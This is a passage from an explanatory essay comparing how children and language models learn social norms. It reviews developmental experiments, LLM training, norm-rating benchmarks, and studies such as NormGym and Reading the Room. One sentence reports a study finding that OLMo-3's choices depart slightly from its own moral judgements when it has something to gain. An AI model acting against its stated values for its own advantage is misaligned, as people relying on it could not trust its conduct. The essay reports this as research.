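Lew-Levy and colleagues carried out the plan with 179 children and adults, fewer than the planned 200. Each participant chose between keeping two sweets and keeping one while giving the other to an anonymous person. They made this choice once for a member of their own group and once for a member of the other group. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's choices, starting at an infant rate of giving that the groups shared and ending at an adult rate, and calculated the age at which 95% of the change was complete.

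The results did not support the prediction. The researchers had decided in advance to count a probability above 0.75 as support, but the probability that sharing within the group came first was 0.43 for the Bandongo and 0.57 for the BaYaka, both close to chance. The estimated ages of completion were between 11.5 and 13.3, but the margins of error ran from about five to 20.

Lew-Levy and colleagues conclude that children acquire both norms by middle childhood because they regularly see the groups cooperate. The game is weak evidence for this. The estimated rate of sharing was 42% in infancy and between 36% and 45% in adulthood, so there was hardly any change whose timing could be estimated. The BaYaka regard sharing as an obligation, yet they gave away a sweet only about 40% of the time. The researchers say that an anonymous game is unlikely to reflect how people share with neighbours they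 know. In their interviews, more children said they knew how to share within their group than across groups, and this difference grew with age, which hints at the predicted pattern.

### Other apes and the question of animal norms

If chimpanzees enforced norms on behalf of others, doing so would probably not require a uniquely human adaptation. Katrin Riedl and colleagues tested this in 2012 by giving chimpanzees the chance to punish a thief. Dominant chimpanzees retaliated when another chimpanzee took their own food, but not when it took a third chimpanzee's, even if the victim was a relative.

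Chimpanzees sometimes break up fights between others. Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues described this in 2012 as a sign of concern for the community. Tomasello thinks it mainly benefits the chimpanzee that steps in, since a fight nearby may harm him too. An observer who sees only the intervention cannot easily tell these motives apart, and a chimpanzee may stop a fight without thinking that fighting is wrong.

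Heyes suggests that human punishment may rest on motives that other species share. Outside the laboratory, she argues, people rarely give anything up to punish someone who has wronged a stranger. In experiments they may do so to make a good impression, because they know a researcher is watching. Many animals also attack others that fail to cooperate, and rodents will work for a chance to fight.

This argument works better for punishment that requires a sacrifice from the punisher than for enforcement in general. Most human sanctions require little sacrifice, like a frown, a bit of gossip or a child's "It doesn't go like that!" Three-year-olds correct people who have done them no harm, and no comparable habit is known in chimpanzees. But this difference doesn't show whether the human habit is inherited or learned, because humans also have language and grow up among adults who constantly correct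 them.

Whether animals have norms depends partly on how norms are defined. Tomasello defines them as expectations shared by a whole group, and sees no sign of them in other apes. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, ask Heyes whether her theory allows for normative animals. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, answers that it does, because an animal can follow and enforce norms without thinking about a rule, and needs language only to comment on them.

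Her example is a vervet monkey that joins a new group and adopts the group's food preferences. The monkey would be following a norm if it changed its diet because the others rewarded it for eating their usual food or punished it for eating something else. If it merely copied them, the shared diet would be a regularity rather than a norm. Researchers therefore need to observe how the group reacts to newcomers as well as what the newcomers eat.

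### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Much of the evidence fits both positions: norms exist in all societies, three-year-olds protest, sharing diverges in middle childhood, and apes do not correct each other as children do. Heyes complains that researchers usually test whether their own theory predicts a result without checking whether a rival theory predicts the same one. She proposes experiments in which the predictions differ:

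| What the experimenter does first | Prediction if general learning explains the behaviour | Prediction if a specialised capacity explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the puppet's "wrong" action as familiar as the adult's | Children protest less | Little change |
| Rewards children for doing the opposite of what an adult does | Children protest when the puppet copies the adult | Little change |
| Rewards children for copying outsiders or careless people | They quickly learn to copy them | They learn this slowly or not at all |

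These predictions are less distinct than they look, because a smile or a prize from an adult also signals approval, and an evolved capacity for learning norms ought to use such signals. A child rewarded for doing the opposite might conclude that the opposite is the rule. Likewise, if she has often seen people lift the board, she may decide that lifting it is allowed.

An experimenter could avoid this by making the action familiar without any person performing it. For example, the board could repeatedly tip by itself, sliding the block into the gutter. The child would get used to the sight without learning anything about how people dax. If she then protests less when Max lifts the board, surprise must have been part of the reason for her protest. If she protests as much as before, that would be strong evidence against Heyes's explanation. Rewards could similarly come from a machine that drops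 a sticker, with no adult looking pleased.

Some existing experiments are hard to explain with a simple version of her account. In the pretend games, three-year-olds objected to Lola's toothbrushing much more at the zoo than at Bob's house. The action was familiar in both cases, so children must have linked it to the place. General learning can produce that link too, since animals learn that an action is rewarded in one setting and not in another. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy reply to Heyes that many studies control for how regular and familiar an action is. She accepts this, but says that few of them were designed to test a specific rival explanation.

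Heyes also cites evidence that people confuse what is common with what is right. Adults were told the length of each example of an invented hunting tool, called a "stagnar", and how good it was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar mixed the average length with the ideal one. Children and adults also disapprove of animals that behave unlike others of their species. Heyes argues that a mechanism specialised for norms should not mix up these kinds of information so regularly.

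Chudek and Henrich could answer part of this. In their theory, selection favoured people who adopted common practices, which would explain why common things seem right. Disapproval of an unusual animal is harder for them to explain, because nobody needs to coordinate with the animal. They could call this disapproval a harmless mistake, but they would then need to predict which mistakes a specialised capacity should make.

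The most useful evidence would come from following individual children over time. Researchers could record how often, and for what, a family corrects a child from the first year on, then watch how the same child reacts when a puppet breaks a new rule. If children who were rarely corrected protested as early and as often as the rest, general learning would be a poor explanation for their protests. If they protested later, researchers would still have to rule out the genes that parents and children share as the cause, for example by studying adopted children.

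## Learning norms from text

Heyes and her critics disagree about what children inherit, but both describe a learner who lives among people. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does not live among people, and most of what it can produce about manners, fairness or queueing comes from human writing. Its successes and failures can therefore help show how much information about norms language carries by itself, as long as researchers can tell which part of its training caused them.

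### Two stages of training

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token by giving every possible token a probability. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's billions of numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability.

Suppose the text reads: "The priest was still speaking when Tom's phone rang. Tom turned red, switched it off and whispered, 'I'm so sorry.'" "Happy" or "tired" could also follow "I'm so", but a model can predict "sorry" much better if its weights already reflect the norm that phones should not ring during a church service. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. The penalty is 2.3 if the model gave "sorry" a probability of 0.1, and 0.5 if it gave 0.6.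 Anything that helps the model predict such sentences lowers the penalty, so the text does not have to state the rule about phones. But "turned red" and "whispered" suggest an apology on almost any occasion, so one good guess does not show that the model has learned about phones in church.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, whether or not the behaviour in that text is good. If the next line of a novel is an insult, training makes the model more likely to produce that insult at that point. The result is a "base model", which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with more questions.

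Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers the model has produced and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that tens of thousands of people supply such ratings. Each rating is in effect a sanction, so a chatbot learns from people's approval and disapproval as well as from text.

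### What the two learners have to go on

Language models receive far more language than children do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of language, estimated in 2023 that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. At that rate, a three-year-old who corrects Max has encountered at most about 23 million. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so Llama 3.1 received roughly half a million times as many words as the three-year-old.

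A child also gets information in forms that text lacks. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, contrast the models' diet of text with the sights, sounds and conversation from which children learn language. For norms, the main differences are these:

| Evidence | In text | In a child's life |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rules | Plentiful, from many communities | Fewer, mostly local |
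| Violations and reactions to them | Plentiful, as a writer chose to tell them | Fewer, but the child sees what happened |
| People quietly following a rule | Writers seldom mention it | All day long |
| Tone, faces and timing | Only if a writer describes them | Nearly always present |
| Approval or correction of the learner's own acts | None in pretraining, ratings in post-training | Many times a day |

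If 200 people read quietly in a library while one man shouts into his phone, anyone who writes about it will write about the man. A learner who only counted descriptions would conclude that people often shout in libraries. The learner could correct this mistake by noticing that the descriptions are complaints, because people rarely complain about what everyone does and accepts. Text is therefore a better guide to what people disapprove of than to how often they do it. This matters because, when the two conflicted, adults in Bicchieri and Xiao's dictator game followed what others had done rather than what others thought was right.

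Writers also tend to leave out a rule's scope. Someone who posts online that guests must take off their shoes may not mention that she lives in Finland. The girl who watched corrections in the nursery corridor could see where she was, and could take into account that she had spent the whole morning there. A model has to infer the place from the rest of the text, which may not contain any clues.

Tone and timing help a child identify what she did wrong. If her father frowns just as she licks her knife, she has little doubt what he objects to. The mothers in Dahl's recordings used different tones for harm and for danger, but a transcript might show only "No!" in both cases. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) adds that models train without the social setting in which children get to know the people around them and can use that knowledge to predict what those people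 will do.

Pretraining corrects the model's output one token at a time, but only for failing to match the text. By contrast, when a child mistreats her brother, her mother corrects her for the act itself, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

Comparing word counts may be unfair to the models. A baby starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts with random weights, so pretraining may have to supply some of what evolution gave the baby. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* mentions the argument that model training resembles evolution more than childhood, but reports no experiments relevant to it.

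### Predicting what people find appropriate

Despite these gaps, models can estimate very accurately what people will say about everyday behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired each of 37 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, kissing and reading, with each of 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of the 555 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

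The researchers asked each model five times to estimate the average American rating of every combination, to two decimal places, and averaged its answers. They then calculated how far each model was from the human averages, and how far each person was from the averages for the combinations that person had rated. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three newer models that August. Because people could give only whole numbers, the researchers also compared them with rounded versions of the models' estimates:

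| Model | Average error, in points | People it outperformed | The same, with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings. GPT-5's accounted for 91%, although their average error was larger. GPT-5 ranked the combinations slightly better but placed them less accurately on the scale.

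The comparison with individual people favours the models, because Strimling and colleagues asked people for their own opinions but asked the models for the average opinion. If half the participants rate singing on a bus at 3 and the other half at 7, the average is 5. Every participant is then two points off, while a model that answers 5 is exactly right. The model would beat them all even if they all knew that opinions were divided. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they think their society's standard is. That may be so, but the researchers agree that a fairer test would ask people, like the models, to predict the average.

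The models also made some of the same mistakes. All four rated kissing at the movies 1.5 to 3 points more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there 2 to 3 points less acceptable. Across all the combinations, the correlations between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60.

Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books often show romance in cinemas but rarely show it annoying the people in the next row. They also suggest that "mumble" usually sounds like a criticism, although mumbling may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. Both explanations fit the gaps in what people write about, since hardly anyone describes a neighbour who murmured something and bothered nobody. Reading in church, which people rated at 6.4, could be a similar case. Three of the models rated it too low, perhaps because worshippers following a hymn or prayer in a book are too ordinary to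 mention. But GPT-5 rated it too high, so learning from text does not always lead to this mistake. GPT-4.5's worst error was an estimate of 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated at 7.7, and the newer models did not share that error.

A model that estimates average ratings accurately may still misjudge how much people disagree. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) compared models with people in five countries on situations where a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. For example, a dinner guest in India wants to start while the food is hot, but custom requires waiting for the host. The models often picked the answer most people gave, but they matched the spread of people's answers poorly, with a correlation of 0.24 at best.

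The ratings are even weaker evidence of whether a model would follow a norm, or object when someone else broke it. A three-year-old who corrects Max does so without being asked, though she could not fill in a questionnaire about 555 situations. The task also covers norms that Americans have written about for generations, so it does not test how a model would handle an invented one.

### Before and after post-training

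Strimling and colleagues credit the models' accuracy to learning from language alone. Their experiment cannot support that claim, because all four models had been through post-training and may have learned something about appropriateness from people's ratings of polite and rude answers. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers need base models, which developers release for some open systems but rarely for the leading commercial ones.

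Several recent studies have looked for moral concepts inside language models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models, some base models and the rest their post-trained versions. They recorded the models' internal activity during short stories about harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disobedience or impurity, and compared it with the activity for breaches of convention. The difference gave them a direction for each moral concern, meaning a pattern of activity that gets stronger when a text involves that concern. The directions also distinguished between Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about different moral concerns. Artificially strengthening a direction shifted the model's moral answers accordingly. The base models already had this structure, and post-training changed parts of it.

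Information about morality appears early in pretraining. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) followed a small open model, OLMo-2 1B, through its first 36,000 training steps. At 37 points, the researchers tested whether a simple classifier could tell moral from neutral sentences using the model's internal activity. After 1,000 steps, the classifier could do this when the sentences differed in one loaded word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted". When the moral meaning depended on how several words combined, the model needed about 5,000 steps, and the classifier reached only about 77% accuracy, compared with about 97% for single words. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that the arrangement of moral concepts in the same model had largely formed by steps 2,000 to 5,000, while accuracy kept rising.

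These studies are good evidence that models can learn moral distinctions from text alone. They are weaker evidence about conventions, which Yu and colleagues used mainly for comparison. A model can also contain information that an act is wrong without using it to decide what to do.

Borah and colleagues tested something closer to conventions by having models choose between upholding a custom and allowing a personal preference. After post-training, Llama allowed the preference much more often than its base version did, and Qwen somewhat more often. Mistral and DeepSeek allowed it less often, and Mistral usually upheld the custom even when both people in the story preferred to ignore it. Developers may have differed in how much they rewarded respect for others, which favours the custom, and helpfulness, which favours what the user wants. Whatever the reason, these changes show that a chatbot's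 treatment of customs depends partly on its post-training.

Base models and chatbots are hard to compare fairly. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measured how far a model's choices depart from its own moral judgements when the model has something to gain. It found a small gap in OLMo-3 both before and after post-training. But a base model has no chat format, so the researchers had to give it the questions as plain text to complete, a format that gives misleading results for chatbots. They therefore treat the base model's result as descriptive, not as a valid comparison with the chatbot.

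Another approach is to search the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched the moral reasoning of OLMo-2-32B to similar passages in its training text, most of them in the pretraining data. However, a matching passage may not be the source of the model's reasoning. Post-training data, for example, contain many step-by-step explanations, which may resemble a model's answers in style even if the content came from elsewhere.

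These results suggest that pretraining supplies much of the information and that post-training affects how a model uses it. None of these studies used everyday ratings like those in the August 2025 experiment, so it is still unknown how much of that success could come from text alone.

### People as completers of patterns

Some researchers think that people handle norms much as language models do. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) propose modelling a person as if she had a language model in her brain. They present this as a useful way of thinking, without insisting that it describes how people really are. The revised version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), focuses on human behaviour.

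In the theory, people usually decide what to do by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this one. They answer by completing a pattern, as a language model completes a sentence. The answer depends on the weights of the person's neural network, which change slowly through repetition, and on memories of particular events, which work like the text in a chatbot's prompt. For example, suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana. She will probably eat the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. She doesn't need to remember a rule against eating the plate, because her weights already make that very unlikely.

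Leibo and colleagues build their definitions on this idea:

- A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. If the precedents had been different, so would the behaviour.
- A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval.
- A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages the alternative, across a large group of people who are mostly strangers.

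Their definition of a convention is broader than Lewis's. It even includes brushing one's teeth in the morning, if people do it only because their parents taught them to. Their definition of a norm is narrower than the ones described so far, because it excludes a rule that only one family enforces.

The theory also specifies what it takes for someone to be sensitive to sanctions. Let *a* be an action, *c* a situation and *m* a person's memories. Now add some memories, *s*, of people doing *a* in such a situation and meeting with disapproval. The person is sensitive to that kind of sanction if

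p(a | c, m + s) < p(a | c, m)

Seeing others meet with disapproval for doing something makes a person less likely to do it in the same setting, even if the disapproval harms no one. For example, when a friend remarks that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister doesn't hear it, but the listener learns something about how prime ministers should behave.

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that established norms tend to persist in a population and that newcomers will adopt them by observing who gets sanctioned for what. Newcomers also learn to impose the same sanctions, because sanctioning is itself a convention. Leibo and colleagues argue for these conjectures in their 2026 paper but do not test them.

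A child is the most obvious newcomer, and some of the experiments with children fit well. The 18-month-olds who held back from copying after an adult got angry at someone else were sensitive to sanctions in this sense. The children at the Vancouver museum who followed an older child's example and punished equal splits behaved as we would expect if sanctioning spreads by precedent.

However, the theory is an incomplete account of childhood because it starts with an actor who already has a culture. The 2026 paper acknowledges that it explains less about how people develop before they acquire one. The paper takes no position on nature versus nurture, stating only that most of the network's basic wiring forms while a child learns her first language.

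This gap matters for the experiments with three-year-olds. Many of them objected to Max after watching one man handle some objects, although nobody had sanctioned anyone. Leibo and colleagues could say that the children's networks had already absorbed a general expectation that adults have proper ways of doing things, but Heyes and her critics disagree about where that expectation comes from. The definition of a norm also excludes much of what a toddler learns first, because the people who enforce the rules at home are not strangers.

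Another difficulty is explaining what makes a sanction unpleasant. Leibo and colleagues argue that people learn from their surroundings which signals express disapproval, though they accept that a few, such as ostracism, may be nearly universal. If babies respond to an angry voice before they have had much chance to learn what it means, at least some sanctions must work without being learned from a culture.

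The theory differs from Heyes's in a testable way. In her account, a Victorian child stands up for adults because standing up once brought smiles. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, repetition and precedent should be enough to establish the behaviour. An experimenter could let children see or perform an action many times without approval, and check whether they then treat it as the thing to do. A negative result would not necessarily refute the theory, because almost any behaviour, including careful calculation of costs and benefits, can be described as the completion of some pattern. Leibo and colleagues regard this breadth as an advantage, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove.

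### Transmission and truth

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues think that models and children have much less in common. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compares language models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people already know. Children also learn this way, for example when they overimitate, copying a method without checking it. But they also investigate the world themselves and revise their beliefs when the results surprise them. Yiu and colleagues argue that nothing in pretraining rewards a model for doing this.

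They tested the idea by asking which object could replace a missing tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for instance, one could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. The ruler belongs with the compass, but only the teapot does the job. In a separate task, participants said which object went best with the compass. The percentages of expected answers were:

| | Goes with the usual tool | Can replace the usual tool |
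|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged three to seven | 88% | 85% |
| 30 adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 70% | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

The models did worse than children on both tasks, but most fell much further behind when they had to find a new use for something. GPT-4 came fairly close to the children. Yiu and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to its training on images or to human feedback.

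The researchers also used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes the machine needs two together. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying things, but models given descriptions of the children's experiments did not. Some of the models cited the researchers' own published articles as the source of their answers.

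Newer models have done better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and models a similar machine and let them choose their own tests. When the machine needed two objects together, GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 attempts, compared with 34 of 51 adults. When either object was enough, GPT-5 succeeded every time and 48 of 51 adults did. Other models were much less reliable. DeepSeek's chat model succeeded on the two-object rule only once in 24 attempts. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 study found that models tended to assume one object was enough, a bias that adults share and young children do not. Samiei and colleagues did not test children, so their results do not show how GPT-5 compares with a four-year-old.

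Gopnik's broader view does not depend on these scores. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues argued that large models are a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies, because they condense what many people know into a form that others can use. Farrell and Shalizi repeated in *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that it is a category error to regard such models as developing into self-motivated agents. This is partly a dispute about what to call them. GPT-5 chose tests, observed the results and drew the right conclusion, so it was investigating something, whatever we call it. But it did so after post-training and because researchers had given it a machine to experiment on, so its success does not show that predicting text is enough.

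Norms are an unusual case for the contrast between transmission and truth. A child who copies a useless poke at a box may be wrong about how the box works, and she can find that out by testing it. But if she copies the way people dax, no fact about bats and blocks could prove her wrong, because the right way to dax is whatever the players treat as right. A system that is good at passing on what people say and do should therefore learn norms more easily than physics, which may be part of why models predicted ratings so well.

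Yet some norms vary from house to house, such as whether people mind feet on the table. No one can learn a particular family's rule from books, but a toddler can put her feet up and watch her father's face. Samiei and colleagues' experiment with adults suggests that people may learn more from such tests when they choose the tests themselves. With the two-object rule, 69% of the adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests. Nobody has shown that toddlers likewise learn more about table manners from putting their own feet on the table than from watching a sibling do it.

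## Learning an unfamiliar norm: children and language models compared

Neither a child nor a language model can already know a rule that an experimenter has just made up. Invented rules therefore allow a fairer comparison than rules about queueing, which a model has read about in many texts. The invented rules also need to be arbitrary, such as requiring a bat for a made-up activity called "daxing", because a learner could guess a sensible rule without watching anyone.

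Arbitrary rules test normative competence, the ability to work out from behaviour and sanctions which norms a community enforces, and to act on them. Learners can't know such a rule in advance, but they may still have a good idea of what kind of rule to look for. Children have heard "no" many times, and models have read about queues and exits.

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested language models in this way. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University is an author of both, but they differ in ways that affect the comparison with children.

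### A café with a hidden rule

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, put a model in a simulated café drawn on a grid. The model controls a newcomer among several other customers, who follow a script. The newcomer has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and can move one square or wait at each step. The café also has a rule that nobody explains. There are 50 such rules, of four kinds:

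| Kind of rule | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Customers may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step left, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Customers in orange, green and blue shirts must each use a different door |

Customers can break the rule, but a red X then marks the offender for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for breaking the rule, twice what it earns for reaching a goal. At least one other customer ignores the rule, so the newcomer can also learn from seeing others sanctioned. At every step, the model writes down its current guess at the rule.

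After 200 steps, the researchers freeze the model's last description of the rule and start new episodes, three in the café and three in another place, such as a library or a bank. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route to the goals breaks the rule. The newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without breaking the rule.

| | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
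| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best adult for each rule (25 rules) | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the rule, so it had failed mostly because it had not learned the rule. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly as well in new places as in the café, which suggests they had not merely memorised routes through it.

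The overall scores do not show the large differences between kinds of rules. Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of the café episodes with queueing rules, compared with 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With allocation rules, GPT-5.6 Sol did better, succeeding in 48% of episodes to Opus 5's 30%. Each model went through the learning phase only once per rule, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could have contributed to these differences.

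The human figure is based on only the best result for each rule. Fifty adults each tried two of 25 randomly chosen rules, so about four people attempted each one. Suppose for simplicity that every attempt either succeeds or fails, and that each person has a 41% chance of success. The chance that at least one of four people succeeds is then 1 − 0.59⁴, or 88%. So the table could look the same even if an ordinary adult did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues used the human results to check that people could solve the tasks, and the results do show that, but no children took part.

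The models in the table are no longer the newest. Results for their successors do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so these scores do not establish the limit of what language models can do.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger models improved their descriptions of the rule mostly in the first 50 steps. After that they improved little, although they kept breaking the rule and receiving sanctions. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade each description against the true rule. Human raters checked a sample of 300 grades and agreed with about 70% of them.

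The descriptions improved most after the model's own violations, less after it saw someone else break the rule, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that customers must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other customers made 173 such moves without being sanctioned, but the model kept its rule until it was sanctioned for one of its own moves.

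These 173 moves were good evidence against GPT-5.6 Sol's rule. Because nobody corrected running in the other rooms, the girl in the nursery corridor could give up the idea that it was forbidden everywhere. The model could have rejected its rule in the same way. Its prompt covered only the last ten steps, but at about three such moves per step, it would still have contained around 30 counterexamples at a time.

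A newcomer could be expected to learn more from its own violations because, if it acts on what it believes, it gets a sanction only when its belief is wrong or incomplete. Much of what other customers do fits several possible rules. The prompts may also have contributed to the difference, since they described the model's own sanctions in words, while other customers' sanctions appeared as marks in the picture. A model that is poor at reading pictures could miss those marks. Researchers could check this by describing everyone's sanctions in the same words and seeing whether the difference remains.

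The adults said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations. These are self-reports, but even 18-month-olds can learn from anger directed at someone else.

Models also described rules that did not exist. Li and colleagues split each final description into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of the rules Opus 5 wrote down, 43% had no basis in the true rule or the instructions. In one case, it correctly described how the queue bent to the left but added a compulsory exit route and several areas customers had to avoid. Such unnecessary rules may be harmless, or they may send the newcomer on a detour.

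Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. They tried four kinds of exercise: picking the rule from a list, choosing a permitted move, judging whether another customer's move broke the rule, and a mixture of the last two. The untrained model never succeeded in the café, while training on the mixture, which worked best, raised the success rate to 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes.

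The model had learned the exercises quite well. For example, its accuracy at judging other customers' moves rose from 53% to 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. But when it had to learn a new rule in the café, it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others. This result provides little evidence about larger models, which may benefit more from the same training.

### A rule for joining the conversation

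In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) give models a rule about how to talk. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, discusses difficult multiple-choice questions with two copies of another small model, GPT-5 Nano. The two copies share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed their rule. Otherwise they answer "No response." The newcomer gets more questions right when it sees their reasoning, so it can benefit from learning the rule.

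There are 48 rules. A message might have to contain a tick, begin with "Great question!", have fewer than 30 words, or use the invented word "drendal" in place of "and". The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more and more over 50 questions.

A newcomer model that had only a record of past discussions largely failed to follow the rules, even when Wynn and colleagues used Claude Sonnet instead of a small model. Its instructions didn't mention a rule and only asked it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others were unwilling to engage. Part of the difficulty was therefore suspecting that a rule existed at all. This is reasonable to test, since people who join a group often have to work that out too.

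The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a second model that studies the transcripts and edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four versions:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the transcripts, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first describes the rule, then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages that were accepted with messages that met with silence.
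- Theory of Mind also estimates what each of the other agents believes the rule to be.

The results depended heavily on the model inside the module. Messages followed the rule 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 Nano. The results also depended on the kind of rule. Modules followed rules about inserting a symbol or fixed phrase 61% of the time, but rules about using a word an exact number of times only 17%. A model may learn that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. Telling the module the rule, as in the café test, would show how many of the failures happened this way.

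### Copying the quirks too

In a further experiment, individual members of the group had habits that nobody enforced. For example, one member might always include a star when the rule required a lightning bolt. The modules often copied the habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. One module inferred that every message had to contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", although only the lightning bolt was necessary.

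The instructions explain some of this copying. The Direct Edit module had to make each message "consistent with the communication patterns observed" in the transcripts. A star is one of those patterns, so adding one followed the instructions. The Contrastive module had stricter instructions to find the smallest rule that explained the difference between accepted and rejected messages. The two versions that took sanctions into account copied somewhat less, but they still copied, so the wording of the Direct Edit prompt isn't the only cause.

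Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage. They limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing at least 12 numbered steps. A newcomer that copied a sonnet would have little room left for its answer. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly all modules and models, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. The researchers conclude that the models had been imitating indiscriminately all along.

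The drop fits that explanation, but it could have other causes. A model that must answer briefly has less room to reason, so it may get more questions wrong without copying anything. Sonnets in the transcripts may also make a small symbol harder to notice. Some of the habits, like reasoning in numbered steps, look like a sensible way to answer a hard question. The researchers introduced the word limit and the long habits together, so we can't tell from the drop alone which was responsible. The newcomer's standard instructions already mention a 200-word limit, which makes it less clear what changed. It would be more informative to compare how often the models copied each habit with and without the limit, and to test the limit with short habits too.

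### Are children more selective?

Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children, who they say copy useless actions because they take them for norms, but copy less when copying has a downside. Children did copy less in Keupp and colleagues' 2016 study, where copying destroyed something valuable, but they kept copying in Lyons and colleagues' competition, where it wasted time. Running out of words is more like losing time in a race than like breaking someone's property, so by that comparison the models behaved much as children do.

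Children also infer rules that nobody enforces. In one study, they did so after watching an adult play with objects from a rubbish bag. Li and colleagues would have counted such a rule as spurious if a model had written it down on so little evidence.

The models nevertheless had better evidence than these children. A child who sees one adult act once cannot tell a habit from a rule. In the debates, a habit belonged to an individual agent, so the newcomer could see another member of the group take part without it. Children seem to use such evidence to some extent, since a single counterexample in Butler and colleagues' puppet study weakened their commitment to a rule they had not been taught. This finding is better support than the experiments on cost for the claim that children are selective, though it concerns how children correct others, not what they copy.

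A test in the café is more favourable to models. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other customers an extra habit, such as pausing after every move or using the same exit. Departing from the habit brought no sanction. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the rule, and it still succeeded every time with six of the eight.

It did worse with the other two rules, which both forbade using a particular door. In one case, it interpreted the pauses as customers queueing and giving way to each other, and missed the rule about the door. So the habit did mislead it, though less directly than the star misled the modules in the debates.

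Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree:

| | Debate | Café |
|---|---|---|
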